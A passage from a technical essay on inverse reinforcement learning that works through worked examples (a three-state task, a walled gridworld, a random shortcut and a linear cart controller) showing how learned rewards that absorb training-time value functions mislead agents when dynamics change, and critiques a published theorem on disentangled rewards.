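How large c turns out to be depends on how the learner chooses among the rewards that fit. Take a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. A and B offer no choice, so all the information is in what the expert does at S. That depends on one number, the gap between the soft Q-values of a and b. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the rewards for leaving A and B, the gap is

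r(S,a) − r(S,b) + γ(r(A) − r(B)).

The value of returning to S is the same on both routes, so it cancels. For the true reward the gap is 2γ = 1.8, and the expert chooses a on 86% of its visits to S. Any reward function with a gap of 1.8 produces the same behaviour. This condition is one equation in four reward values, so three numbers remain free, one per state, which matches the count by Cao and colleagues.

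Suppose the learner keeps one adjustable number for each state and action, and breaks ties by choosing the fitting reward with the smallest sum of squares. This is the limit of ridge regression, a standard fitting method that adds a small penalty on squared size. The gap gives the four rewards the weights 1, −1, γ and −γ, and the smallest set of numbers that reaches a given weighted sum is proportional to its weights. So the learned rewards are k, −k, γk and −γk for some k. Their gap is k(2 + 2γ²), which must equal 2γ, so k = γ/(1 + γ²). Since the reward for choosing a is also γc,

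c = 1/(1 + γ²).

The reward for leaving A confirms this: γk = γ²/(1 + γ²), which is 1 − c.

At γ = 0.9 the share is 1/1.81, or 0.552, and it is above the threshold of ½ for every γ below 1. A reward at S counts in full towards the choice, while a reward at A or B comes a step later and is discounted, so the smallest rewards that explain the behaviour put more of the credit on the choice. The table compares four rewards that explain the expert equally well. The entries for b and for leaving B are the negatives of those for a and for leaving A.

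| Share absorbed (c) | Reward for choosing a | Reward for leaving A | Sum of squares | Round trip through a after the swap | How often a soft-optimal agent chooses a after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true reward) | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.9 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.905 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.552 (smallest) | 0.497 | 0.448 | 0.895 | 0.094 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.9 | 86% |

The true reward has the largest sum of squares of the four. The reward with the smallest sum is barely past the threshold, so a soft-optimal agent that uses it chooses almost at random. A strictly optimal agent that uses it still has the full loss of 9.47.

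The penalty isn't even necessary. Suppose the learner starts with zeros and raises the likelihood of the expert's actions by gradient ascent. Every update changes the four numbers in the proportions 1, −1, γ and −γ, because the likelihood depends on them only through the gap. The learned reward is therefore always a multiple of these weights, and full training leads to the same c. After the swap, the gap becomes

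r(S,a) − r(S,b) − γ(r(A) − r(B)) = 2k(1 − γ²),

which is positive for any positive k. Stopping early or using a heavy penalty makes k smaller but still leaves the agent preferring a. A neural network shares parameters between states, so the calculation does not carry over to it directly.

Other familiar tie-breakers can do worse. Penalizing absolute values instead of squares, which statisticians do to set as many numbers as possible to zero, removes the rewards for leaving A and B and gives c = 1. The kind of anchor tried on the plant, a convention among economists that fixes one action's reward at zero in every state, gives the same result. A and B have only one action each, so the convention sets both of their rewards to zero and puts the whole gap of 1.8 at S. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls this convention a normalization that does not restrict which preferences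 the model can represent, which is correct within a single environment.

Least squares can also help if the learner uses it to choose the value function that makes the reward vary as little as possible with the action, as Cao and colleagues suggest. Here that makes the rewards for a and b equal (c = 0), so the agent adapts to the swap. This works because the true reward in this example doesn't depend on the action. In the plant example, watering takes effort, so the true reward depends on the action and the same method would absorb a potential difference of 1.33 between healthy and dry. The resulting winter penalty of 0.48 is still below the 0.73 at which a strictly optimal owner goes wrong.

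### The theorem that the example was meant to prove

Fu and colleagues use the three states to prove that a reward r'(s,a,s') that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only (Theorem 5.2). They assume that the true reward is state-only. Without this assumption the theorem would be false, because a true reward that includes the effort of watering depends on the action but is still disentangled with respect to itself.

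Even with the assumption, the theorem as stated conflicts with the 1999 result of Ng, Harada and Russell. Consider

r'(s,a,s') = r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where Φ is not constant. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics, so r' is disentangled for all of them, yet it depends on the next state. Gleave and Toyer restate the 1999 result for strictly optimal policies and prove a version for soft-optimal ones.

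The three states provide a counterexample. With γ = 1 and the original potential, r' is +1 for arriving at A and −1 for arriving at B, whichever action the agent used, and 0 for returning to S. In training, r' equals the learned reward in every entry of the first table. After the swap, a leads to B with reward −1 and b leads to A with reward +1, so the agent correctly switches to b.

The paper's algorithm provides a second counterexample. It learns a score of the form g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), and Fu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, g converges to the true reward and h to the value function, up to constants. The complete score is then a shaped version of the true reward, so it is valid under all dynamics even though it is not state-only.

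The proof is meant to show that if r' depends on the action or the next state, some dynamics will change the optimal policy. But it covers only one reward, the one in the first table, which depends on the state and the action but not on the next state. The same error appears in the main text, which says that a shaped reward r̂(s,a,s') can fail under new dynamics but illustrates this with a reward r̂(s,a).

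*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws a distinction that explains the difference. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition function, but redistributing reward among the possible next states is only guaranteed to preserve them under the transition function used to construct it. Absorption does both, and only the redistribution can fail when the dynamics change.

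One example also can't prove a claim about every reward, but a short argument proves it for rewards of the form r'(s,a). Under some dynamics, all actions in a state lead to the same next state. The true reward is state-only, so it makes these actions equally good. If r' gave two of them different rewards, its optimal policies would differ from the true reward's. So any r'(s,a) that is valid under all dynamics must be state-only, as Fu and colleagues concluded.

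For rewards that can depend on the next state, the corresponding conclusion is that r' must be the true reward plus potential shaping. To argue this for soft-optimal agents with at least two actions in every state, let D = r' − r. Under any given dynamics, r and r' produce the same policy only if the average of D over next states equals the expected shaping from some potential f.

- Make a state u absorbing, so that every action there leads back to u. Then D(u,a,u) = γf(u) − f(u), which determines f(u).
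- In another state s, let action a lead to u and action b lead to a second absorbing state v. Then D(s,a,u) − γf(u) and D(s,b,v) − γf(v) must both equal −f(s).
- Repeat this for all pairs of actions and destinations, including s itself as a destination. The result is D(s,a,s') = γf(s') − f(s) everywhere, with a single potential f.

If r' may not depend on s', then f has to be constant, and r' is the true reward plus a constant.

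No published work seems to address the conflict with the 1999 theorem directly. *f-IRL* (2020) repeats Theorem 5.2 for r'(s,a,s') and refers to Fu and colleagues for the proof. Gleave and Toyer rederive the reward-recovery results but omit the claim that a disentangled reward must be state-only. Most published criticism concerns Theorem 5.1, which gives conditions under which a learned state-only reward is disentangled. Cao and colleagues find its condition on the dynamics imprecise about the role of actions and, on some readings, insufficient. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the theorem's proof does not show how the potential depends on γ.

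The mistake matters for the choice of method, because Fu and colleagues use their analysis to argue for learning rewards that depend only on the state. A state-only reward can work after the swap, but so can a reward for arriving at A. That reward is hard to learn because action a never leads to B in training, so the demonstrations contain no information about what that transition should earn. Gleave and Toyer warn that a learned next-state reward may not be a shaped version of the true one on transitions that training rules out. A learner with a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state would leave the unseen entries at their starting value of zero. With the smallest-squares fit, the agent would then choose b after the swap, because only the rewards for leaving A and B would still distinguish the two routes. A learner that generalised from "a, arriving at A" to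 "a, arriving at B" would repeat the original error.

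## A gridworld in which the short route is closed

In the three-state example, the misled agent took the wrong branch but kept moving. When a wall closes a route, the same mechanism can stop an agent permanently. Fu and colleagues observed something similar in a simulated maze. In a small grid, we can calculate by hand how much absorption it takes to stop the agent. The numbers for this grid are illustrative, not published results.

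### The grid and its learned rewards

The grid has nine cells, and the centre is solid. The agent starts at the bottom left and tries to reach the goal at the top middle, where the task ends. Each move gives a reward of −1, and γ = 0.9. In training, the short route (up, up, right) takes three steps and the long way round takes five. At test time, a wall between the middle-left and top-left cells blocks the short route. The double line marks this wall, and the numbers are each cell's distance from the goal without and with the wall.

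```
+-----------------+-----------------+-----------------+
|    top left     |   top middle    |    top right    |
|    1 then 1     |      GOAL       |    1 then 1     |
+=================+-----------------+-----------------+
|   middle left   |     centre      |  middle right   |
|    2 then 6     |     (solid)     |    2 then 2     |
+-----------------+-----------------+-----------------+
|   bottom left   |  bottom middle  |  bottom right   |
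| START 3 then 5  |    4 then 4     |    3 then 3     |
+-----------------+-----------------+-----------------+
```

As is usual, a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. In the gridworld of *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), such a move gives a reward of −1 and most other moves give 0. Here every move gives −1, including moves into walls.

A cell that is d steps from the goal in training has the value V* = −(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(d−1)) = −10(1 − 0.9^d). Suppose the learner absorbs the potential Φ = cV*, where c is again the share absorbed. A step towards the goal leads from distance d to distance d − 1, and V*(d) = −1 + γV*(d−1), so the absorbed term for that step is

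c(γV*(d−1) − V*(d)) = c.

Every step that was best in training therefore earns −1 + c. The same calculation gives −1 + c(1 − γ^d) for a move into a wall and −1 + c(1 − γ^d(1 + γ)) for a step away from the goal. With c = 1, the learned rewards are as follows.

| Cells | V* | Step towards the goal | Move into a wall | Step away from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left, top right | −1 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.71 |
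| Middle left, middle right | −1.90 | 0 | −0.81 | −1.54 |
| Bottom left (start), bottom right | −2.71 | 0 | −0.73 | −1.39 |
| Bottom middle | −3.44 | 0 | −0.66 | none |

For a smaller share, each reward lies the fraction c of the way from −1 to the number in the table.

### Pushing against the wall

The learner set the reward for moving up from the middle-left cell to −1 + c when that move led to the top-left cell, and the reward stays the same after the wall is added. With c = 1, an agent at the start can go up for a reward of 0 and then push against the wall forever, earning 0 each time. The detour begins with a step to the right, which earns −1.39 because it used to lead away from the goal, and the remaining four steps earn 0. Pushing against the wall therefore gives a higher learned return, so the agent never reaches the goal. Its true return is −10, compared with −4.10 for the detour.

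This is the earlier result about advantage rewards at work: the old policy stays optimal whatever the new dynamics are. The leftover term for pushing is

Δ = 0.9 × c × (−1 − (−1.9)) = 0.81c.

Genuine shaping would add only 0.19c for staying in the middle-left cell, and the two parts add up to the c that the agent receives. If the learned reward had been genuine shaping that depended on the next state, the agent would have received −0.81 for each push at c = 1 and would have taken the detour.

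An extra penalty for bumping into walls would not help. Moving up from the middle-left cell never hit a wall in training, so the reward r(s,a) learned there contains no penalty for that move. A little randomness in the agent's choices does not help much either. A Boltzmann-rational agent with λ = 0.1 and c = 1 steps back from the wall about once in five million moves.

### How much absorption traps the agent

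Let d be the length of the best route in training and D its length now. An agent that follows the old route and then keeps pushing where it is closed receives −1 plus an extra c at every step, forever. An agent that takes the detour uses only moves that still lead where they did in training, so its extra rewards are ordinary shaping. They add up to −Φ(s) = −cV*(s), which is worth the same as an extra c on each of the first d steps.

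Compared with the detour, pushing thus has an advantage of c per step from step d onwards, worth cγ^d/(1 − γ) in total. The detour's advantage is that the agent stops paying 1 per step once it arrives, which saves γ^D/(1 − γ). Pushing wins if cγ^d is larger than γ^D, or

c > γ^(D − d).

The threshold is γ raised to the number of extra steps. From the start, the detour takes two extra steps, so the threshold is 0.9² = 0.81. From the middle-left cell, it takes four extra steps, so the threshold is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656.

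| Share absorbed (c) | Learned return of the detour | Learned return of pushing | Choice from the start | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.10 | −10 | Detour | −4.10 |
| 0.5 | −2.74 | −5 | Detour | −4.10 |
| 0.8 | −1.93 | −2 | Detour | −4.10 |
| 0.82 | −1.87 | −1.80 | Pushing | −10 |
| 1 | −1.39 | 0 | Pushing | −10 |

With a share between the two thresholds, such as 0.7, the agent's success depends on where it begins. From the start cell, it turns right and reaches the goal. If it begins next to the new wall, it pushes against the wall forever. A test that always begins from the same cell would not reveal this.

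The table gives the threshold share above which an agent gets stuck. A longer detour lowers this threshold because it delays the benefit of arriving, and heavier discounting lowers it because the delayed benefit then counts for less.

| Discount factor | 2 extra steps | 4 extra steps | 20 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

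In a large maze, then, a small amount of absorption can be enough to trap the agent. Without discounting, however, only c = 1 traps it forever. For any smaller c, each push carries a net penalty of 1 − c, so the total penalty for pushing grows without limit, while the detour from the start has a fixed total penalty of 5 − 3c. At c = 1, pushing carries no penalty and the detour carries a penalty of 2.

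The problem returns if the task stops after N steps. The total penalty for pushing is then at most N(1 − c), and an undiscounted agent at the start prefers pushing when c exceeds (N − 5)/(N − 3). This threshold is 0.71 for a limit of 10 steps and 0.96 for a limit of 50.

### Whether full absorption is realistic

In the three-state example, fixing one action's reward at zero led to full absorption. Averaging over the rewards that fit the demonstrations can also lead to full absorption. Lazzati and Metelli consider a learner who has only the demonstrations to infer the reward from. They propose choosing the policy that does best on average over the rewards that fit the demonstrations and keep the values and advantages within fixed bounds. They prove that planning with the average of those rewards gives this policy.

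For a soft-optimal expert, the rewards that fit its behavior differ only in the value function v. Within the bounds, v is positive as often as it is negative, so it cancels when these rewards are averaged. The average is then a multiple of log π, which fully absorbs the training dynamics. For a strictly optimal expert, the average is equivalent to a reward of 1 for the expert's action in each state it visited and 0 for the other actions there. With that reward, an agent pushing against the new wall earns the maximum at every step.

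Lazzati and Metelli tried these averages in a simulated 10×10 grid where, at test time, each arrow moved the agent in the opposite direction. The agent tended to repeat the expert's actions, even though these now led the other way. Lazzati and Metelli describe this as an attempt to "replay" the demonstrations and do not treat it as a fault. Whether it is a fault depends on what the expert wanted. An expert who wanted to reach the goal could behave identically in training to one who simply liked pressing "up" in the middle-left cell. The agent in the small grid fails only because we stipulated that the true reward is −1 per move.

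### Two changes that do no harm

Suppose the new wall stands between the start and the bottom-middle cell instead. For the move right from the start, the leftover term is 0.9 × c × (−3.44 + 2.71) = −0.66c, which only makes a bad move look worse. The short route is still open and each of its steps still earns −1 + c, the highest reward available, so an agent at the start reaches the goal in three steps for any c.

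An agent at the bottom middle had two equally good routes in training, and a wall now blocks the first step of one. Taking the other adds no steps, so the threshold is γ⁰ = 1. Pushing against the wall can therefore at most tie with taking the open route, and only at full absorption.

The other harmless case keeps the original wall but uses a state-only reward. If the expert is soft-optimal, the learned reward then cannot absorb any potential. At the top-left cell, for example, one move reaches the goal, which has a potential of zero, and another runs into the edge of the grid. The reward may not depend on the action, so both moves must have the same absorbed term, which is possible only if the top-left cell's potential is also zero. The same argument then applies to its neighbour, and so on around the grid. The learner therefore recovers −1 per move. From the middle left, pushing is worth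 −10 and the detour is worth −4.69.

A state-only reward can fail even when the expert is strictly optimal. Suppose the learned reward for each move from the middle-left cell is −0.3 instead of −1. This is consistent with an expert who always begins at the start cell, because up, up, right is still the best route. Once the wall is added, walking to the middle-left cell and remaining there has a return of −1 − 0.9 × 3 = −3.7, which is higher than the detour's −4.10, so the agent stays there.

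A published test on a slightly larger grid also suggests that removing the action from the reward is not enough. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) learned time-varying rewards in an open 5×5 grid, then used them to plan in a grid where barriers blocked some moves. They scored each resulting policy by the log-likelihood it gave to the paths of an agent with the true reward.

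| Policy in the blocked grid | Log-likelihood (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Planned with the true reward | −1.2495 |
| Planned with the reward that Shehab and colleagues learned | −1.2516 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.2851 |
| Planned with a state-only reward that stays fixed over time | −1.3236 |
| Planned with a state-only reward that varies over time | −1.3546 |

Among the rewards that fit, the paper's own method looks for the one that combines the fewest underlying features. It closed 94% of the gap between the old policy and the best one. Both state-only methods did worse than keeping the old policy. Absorption may not be the reason, at least for the fixed reward, which could not match a true reward that changed during the task.

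### How the failure looks from outside

At c = 1, the stuck agent's learned return from the start is 0, the maximum, both in training and after the wall goes up, although its true return falls from −2.71 to −10. An agent that took the detour would have a lower learned return, −1.39. A supervisor who used the learned reward to choose between the two agents would pick the one that never reaches the goal. Adamczyk and colleagues' result implies that a soft-optimal agent's learned values would not fall either.

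The failure is visible only if we score the agent by the true reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) bases its definition of transfer on how far the true return of the policy that is best for the learned reward in the new environment falls short of the best possible. The stuck agent's shortfall from the start state is 10 − 4.10 = 5.90.

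They also prove that, for soft-optimal experts, a reward learned from one expert has only a small shortfall in environments close enough to the original. They measure closeness by the largest angle between the set of terms a reward could absorb in one environment and the set it could absorb in the other. The new wall changes only two of the grid's 28 possible moves, but their general bound on the sine of that angle comes to about 25. A sine cannot exceed 1, so the bound doesn't show that the two environments are close.

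Researchers can calculate the true return in a simulation because they wrote the reward. When people use inverse reinforcement learning because they cannot write down the reward, they have to judge the agent's behaviour in some other way. In the grid, it would be enough to check whether the agent reaches the goal.

Training a new agent in the original environment is a weaker check. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, recommend it for rewards inferred from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Researchers usually judge such a reward by the agent that trained alongside it. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the reward, trained a new agent from scratch and scored it on the true reward. With a simulated running robot, training the first agent for longer raised its true return but lowered the new agents' true return. In a two-room gridworld,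 some new agents got almost no true reward, because the reward model gave falsely high scores in places the first agent had rarely visited.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied the same check to rewards corrected with human feedback. New agents did almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic, blood glucose and a pandemic, although those in the glucose task got worse with much longer training.

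A learned reward that has absorbed a potential would pass this check, because it has the same optimal policies as the true reward under the training dynamics. In the gridworlds of *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), agents trained on a learned reward had almost the same true returns as agents trained on the true reward, even though the two reward functions differed substantially. Detecting absorption requires training the new agent under different dynamics.

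Villin and colleagues ran such a test on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They learned a reward from 100 demonstrations, planned with it in 1,000 unseen environments, and recorded the largest shortfall in true return. When all the demonstrations came from one environment, this shortfall averaged 0.18 for one type of training set and 0.24 for a more varied one. Copying the expert's actions without planning did better, with average shortfalls of 0.15 and 0.20. Villin and colleagues attribute the learned reward's shortfall to the ambiguity that a single environment leaves.

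## A shortcut whose chance of success changes

In the three-state example and the gridworld, each move had only one possible outcome, so the expected shaping in the absorbed term equaled the actual shaping. When outcomes are random, the two differ, and the expected shaping depends on the probabilities of those outcomes in training. The example below uses made-up numbers and changes those probabilities.

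### Acting on a mixture of old and new odds

A traveller chooses between a shortcut and a road. In training, the shortcut leads to a harbour with probability 0.9 and to a bog with probability 0.1, while the road always leads to an inn. The traveller earns 10 for leaving the harbour, 0 for leaving the bog and 6 for leaving the inn, and the trip then ends. The choice itself earns nothing, and there is no discounting. The shortcut earns 9 on average and the road earns 6, so the expert takes the shortcut.

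The optimal values are 9 at the start, 10 at the harbour, 0 at the bog and 6 at the inn. A learner that absorbs a share c of them ends up with these rewards:

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the shortcut | 0 | c(0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) − 9c = 0 |
| Choose the road | 0 | 6c − 9c = −3c |
| Leave the harbour | 10 | 10(1 − c) |
| Leave the bog | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the inn | 6 | 6(1 − c) |

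Now let the shortcut's chance of success change to p'. Under the learned reward, the shortcut is worth 10p'(1 − c) and the road is worth −3c + 6(1 − c) = 6 − 9c. Adding 9c to both doesn't affect the choice, and it turns the comparison into

10 × (0.9c + (1 − c)p') against 6.

The agent therefore behaves like one that has the true reward but believes the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.9c + (1 − c)p', a weighted average of the old and new probabilities. For example, with c = 0.6 and p' = 0.3, it acts as if the probability were 0.66 and takes the shortcut.

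The agent correctly forecasts p' = 0.3, but the old 0.9 enters through the reward, so a better forecast can't help. A deliberately pessimistic forecast can help, but not when c is above two-thirds. In that case 0.9c is above 0.6, and the agent takes the shortcut even if it forecasts that the shortcut never works.

The same mixture can make an agent too cautious. Suppose the shortcut succeeded with probability 0.3 in training, so the expert took the road. Repairs then raise the probability to 0.9, but the agent acts as if the probability were 0.3c + 0.9(1 − c). If c is above ½, the agent stays on the road and earns 3 less in expected reward per trip than it would on the shortcut.

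### Close calls and large errors

Go back to the shortcut that worked nine times in ten. If p' falls below 0.6, the road becomes the better choice. The agent wrongly keeps taking the shortcut when 9c + 10(1 − c)p' is greater than 6, which means

c > (6 − 10p')/(9 − 10p').

| New chance of success (p') | True value of the shortcut | Loss from taking it | Share absorbed above which the agent takes it |
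|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.67 |

When the two routes are nearly equal, very little absorption is enough to flip the choice, but the wrong choice then costs little. An expensive mistake needs a larger share. To see how the two are linked, write L = 6 − 10p' for the loss. In training, the shortcut was ahead by 3. After the change it is behind by L, and under the learned reward its lead is

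3c − (1 − c)L,

a weighted average of the old lead and the new deficit. The agent goes wrong only if this is positive, so L must be smaller than 3c/(1 − c). A learner that has absorbed a tenth of the value function can lose at most 0.33 on a trip, and one that has absorbed a quarter can lose at most 1. At c = ½ the limit is 3, and from two-thirds upwards the agent can lose the full 6.

The 3 in this limit is the shortcut's lead in training. The same share of absorption can therefore cause larger losses when the expert's choice in training was clear-cut. The limit applies to a single trip, so an agent that repeats a slightly wrong choice thousands of times loses thousands of times as much.

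### The same potential in a next-state reward

If the reward can also depend on where the traveller arrives, the learner can include the actual shaping, Φ(s') − Φ(s), instead of its average. When the potential is the whole value function (c = 1), arriving at the harbour earns 10 − 9 = 1, at the bog 0 − 9 = −9 and at the inn 6 − 9 = −3. Leaving any of the three places earns nothing.

The next table gives the total reward for each kind of trip, and then the shortcut's average.

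| Trip | True reward | Next-state reward with actual shaping | State-action reward with absorbed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, reaches the harbour | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Shortcut, ends in the bog | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Road | 6 | −3 | −3 |
| Shortcut on average, p = 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut on average, p' = 0.3 | 3 | −6 | 0 |

Actual shaping lowers the total of every trip by 9, whether it succeeds or not. At p' = 0.3 the shortcut has an expected total of −6 and the road −3, so the agent correctly takes the road. It chooses the better route for any p', because subtracting the same constant from every trip doesn't change which route has the higher expected total.

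The absorbed term lowers the reward for a successful trip by 10 and leaves the reward for a failed one unchanged, so the average reduction is 9 only if nine trips in ten succeed, as they did in training. The potentials therefore cancel only on average, and only at the training odds, whereas in the earlier proof that shaping is harmless they cancelled along each path.

### Moving reward between outcomes

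As in the plant example, though, a learner can also add bonuses to a next-state reward that cancel only at the training odds. Take the true reward and add a bonus of −1 whenever the shortcut succeeds and +9 whenever it fails. In training the bonus averages

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0,

so the shortcut is still worth 9 and the expert behaves exactly as before. At p' = 0.3 the bonus averages 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 9 = 6. The shortcut now looks worth 3 + 6 = 9, and the agent takes it.

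The traveller collects 10 − 1 = 9 on success and 0 + 9 = 9 on failure, as if fully insured, so the shortcut appears to be worth 9 whatever its chance of success. The bonus is also the difference between the last two columns of the table, −1 for a success and +9 for a failure. Full absorption in a state-action reward therefore amounts to harmless shaping plus this harmful transfer of reward from success to failure.

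Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S'-redistribution. It alters the rewards for individual next states but keeps each action's average reward the same under the training dynamics. Demonstrations cannot reveal it, because the expert chooses each action before knowing the outcome and so responds only to the average. Skalse and colleagues prove that the Q-function determines a next-state reward only up to S'-redistribution, so even an expert who could state the exact value of every action would not reveal the change.

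How much damage can redistribution do? For the shortcut, let x be the bonus on success and y the bonus on failure, and pick any number t. The bonus is invisible in training and adds t at p' = 0.3 if

0.9x + 0.1y = 0 and 0.3x + 0.7y = t.

These equations always have a solution, because two different probability distributions both add up to one and so can't be multiples of each other. For t = 6, the solution is x = −1 and y = 9. For t = −100, x is about 16.7 and y is −150. Skalse and colleagues use the same pair of equations for each state and action whose dynamics change to prove their Theorem 4.2, the earlier result that a next-state reward can have any average there.

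The theorem doesn't require a large change. If the chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the shortcut is still worth 8.9 and is still the right choice. But a bonus of 30 on success and −270 on failure, which averages zero in training, now averages −3. This lowers the shortcut's apparent value to 5.9, so the agent takes the road. If neither bonus could exceed 10 in absolute value, they could shift the shortcut's value by only about 0.11 at p' = 0.89. Limiting the size of the rewards therefore gives some protection against small changes, but the general theorem assumes no such limit.

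*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in a slippery gridworld whose edges wrap around. In training, an agent that tries to move right lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One possible reward gives +1 for landing anywhere to the right, −1 for landing anywhere to the left and 0 for straight up or down. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right but +2 for either diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, trying to move right averages +1 under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. If the floor later stops being slippery, an agent maximizing the first reward moves right, while one maximizing the second moves left.

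### What a state-action reward rules out

If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible, because the reward cannot vary between outcomes of the same action in the same state. Skalse and colleagues note in their appendix comparing forms of reward that potential shaping is then "restricted, but not eliminated". In a deterministic environment, the restriction disappears because the state and action determine the next state, so the reward can include any shaping term in full.

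When outcomes are random, state-action rewards are less safe than this description could suggest. Shaping alone fits into r(s,a) only if the potential is the same at every place an action might lead. For the shortcut, that means Φ(harbour) = Φ(bog), and such a potential does no harm at any p'. But absorption combines shaping with redistribution, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the combination allows every potential, even though redistribution alone would allow no change to r(s,a). The potential can therefore still take the values of 10 and 0 that misled the traveller.

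The restriction does not protect against errors for a single random action, because the shortcut's leftover term, (0.9 − p')(Φ(harbour) − Φ(bog)), can take any value if the potential can. It helps when several actions lead to the same places. Suppose a ferry also leads to either the harbour or the bog, and its chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.7 while the shortcut's falls from 0.9 to 0.3. In a state-action reward, the ferry's leftover term is always a sixth of the shortcut's because both depend on the same two potentials, whereas in a next-state reward the two errors can be any pair of numbers.

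An expert's policy leaves far more numbers free in a next-state reward than in a state-action reward. In the environments that Villin and colleagues used, which have 20 states and 5 actions, the policy fixes 80 numbers in either form. That leaves 20 of the 100 numbers free in a state-action reward and 1,920 of the 2,000 in a next-state reward.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026), Hao and colleagues, and Villin and colleagues all define the reward on states and actions alone. This excludes redistribution by assumption, and the assumption can be wrong. An expert in the slippery gridworld might really prefer the diagonals, and then a state-action reward would give the wrong answer on the dry floor.

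Whether the learned reward absorbs the old odds depends largely on what the observer records. Skalse and colleagues note that extra states can usually replace a dependence on the outcome, provided that the data include those states. In the example, the harbour and the bog are separate states, so the reward of 10 can be assigned to the harbour. If the log recorded only which route the traveller chose, a state-action reward would have to give the shortcut its average of 9. The reward would then include the old odds, whichever of the fitting rewards the learner chose.

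### What an ordinary fit does with either form

The smallest-squares rule from the three-state example shows what a learner might pick when the log is complete. If a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 chooses the shortcut on 95% of trips, we can infer only that the shortcut has a lead of 3. The rule again makes each learned number proportional to its weight in that lead.

| Learned reward | State-action form | Next-state form |
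|---|---|---|
| Choosing the shortcut | 0.79 | 0.74 on reaching the harbour, 0.08 on reaching the bog |
| Choosing the road | −0.79 | −0.82 on reaching the inn |
| Leaving the harbour | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Leaving the bog | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Leaving the inn | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Shortcut's lead at p' = 0.3 (true lead −3) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Shortcut's lead at p' = 0 (true lead −6) | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Both learned rewards favour the shortcut even when it always ends in the bog. The state-action fit is equivalent to c of about 0.94, far above the two-thirds at which the odds stop mattering. The next-state fit could have represented harmless shaping, but the rule did not favour it. The bog gets a small positive reward because the expert's favourite route sometimes ended there, and the inn gets a negative one because it is at the end of the route the expert avoided.

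In the three-state example, a next-state reward with the same rule led to the right choice, but only because the swapped transitions were new. Here the expert has already experienced both outcomes, and more demonstrations with the same chance of success would not show which one they wanted.

People could provide that information by comparing finished trips. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between complete trips, if people judge them by total reward, rule out redistribution of reward among outcomes that can occur. Under the true reward, a successful shortcut is worth 10 more than a failed one. The difference falls to 10(1 − c) when a share c is absorbed, and to zero with the −1 and +9 bonus. Either error would therefore show up in how often people prefer the successful trip. This test works only because the shortcut's outcome is random. If every action had a certain outcome,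 the absorbed term would change the total reward of all trips from the same start by the same amount, so comparisons between them would not change.

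## A linear controller whose actuator changes

In the examples so far, the agent picked from a short list of actions, so the learned reward either changed its choice or left it alone. A controller can set a motor or valve anywhere in a range, so even a small absorbed potential shifts the setting a little. The standard model for such systems is linear-quadratic control, in which the next state is a linear function of the state and the control, and the penalty at each step is quadratic in both. This model can still be solved exactly after the actuator, the part that turns a command into movement, becomes stronger or reverses direction. The numbers for the cart below are illustrative calculations, not published results.

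### A cart and its motor

A cart stands at a distance x from a mark on a track. The controller sends the motor a command u, and the cart moves to

x' = x + bu,

where b is the strength of the motor. In training, b = 1. Each step costs x² + u², so the controller should bring the cart to the mark without using large commands. The reward is minus the cost, and there is no discounting.

To solve the problem, guess that the lowest total cost from x is px² for some number p. It must satisfy

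px² = the minimum over u of x² + u² + p(x + u)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −px/(1 + p). Putting this back in gives p² = p + 1, so p is the golden ratio, 1.618. The value function is V*(x) = −1.618x² and the best control is u = −0.618x. The factor 0.618 is called the gain, and it means that each command moves the cart 62% of the way to the mark.

Suppose now that a learner absorbs a share c of the value function, Φ(x) = −1.618cx². As a cost, the absorbed term is 1.618c((x + u)² − x²), and the learned cost can be arranged as

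(1 − c)(x² + u²) + 2.618c(u + 0.618x)².

The first part is the true cost. The second penalizes departures from the old controller, and c sets the balance between them. When the training dynamics are fully absorbed, only 2.618(u + 0.618x)² remains. This term is zero whenever the action is the old controller's, u = −0.618x, so it doesn't specify where the cart should be.

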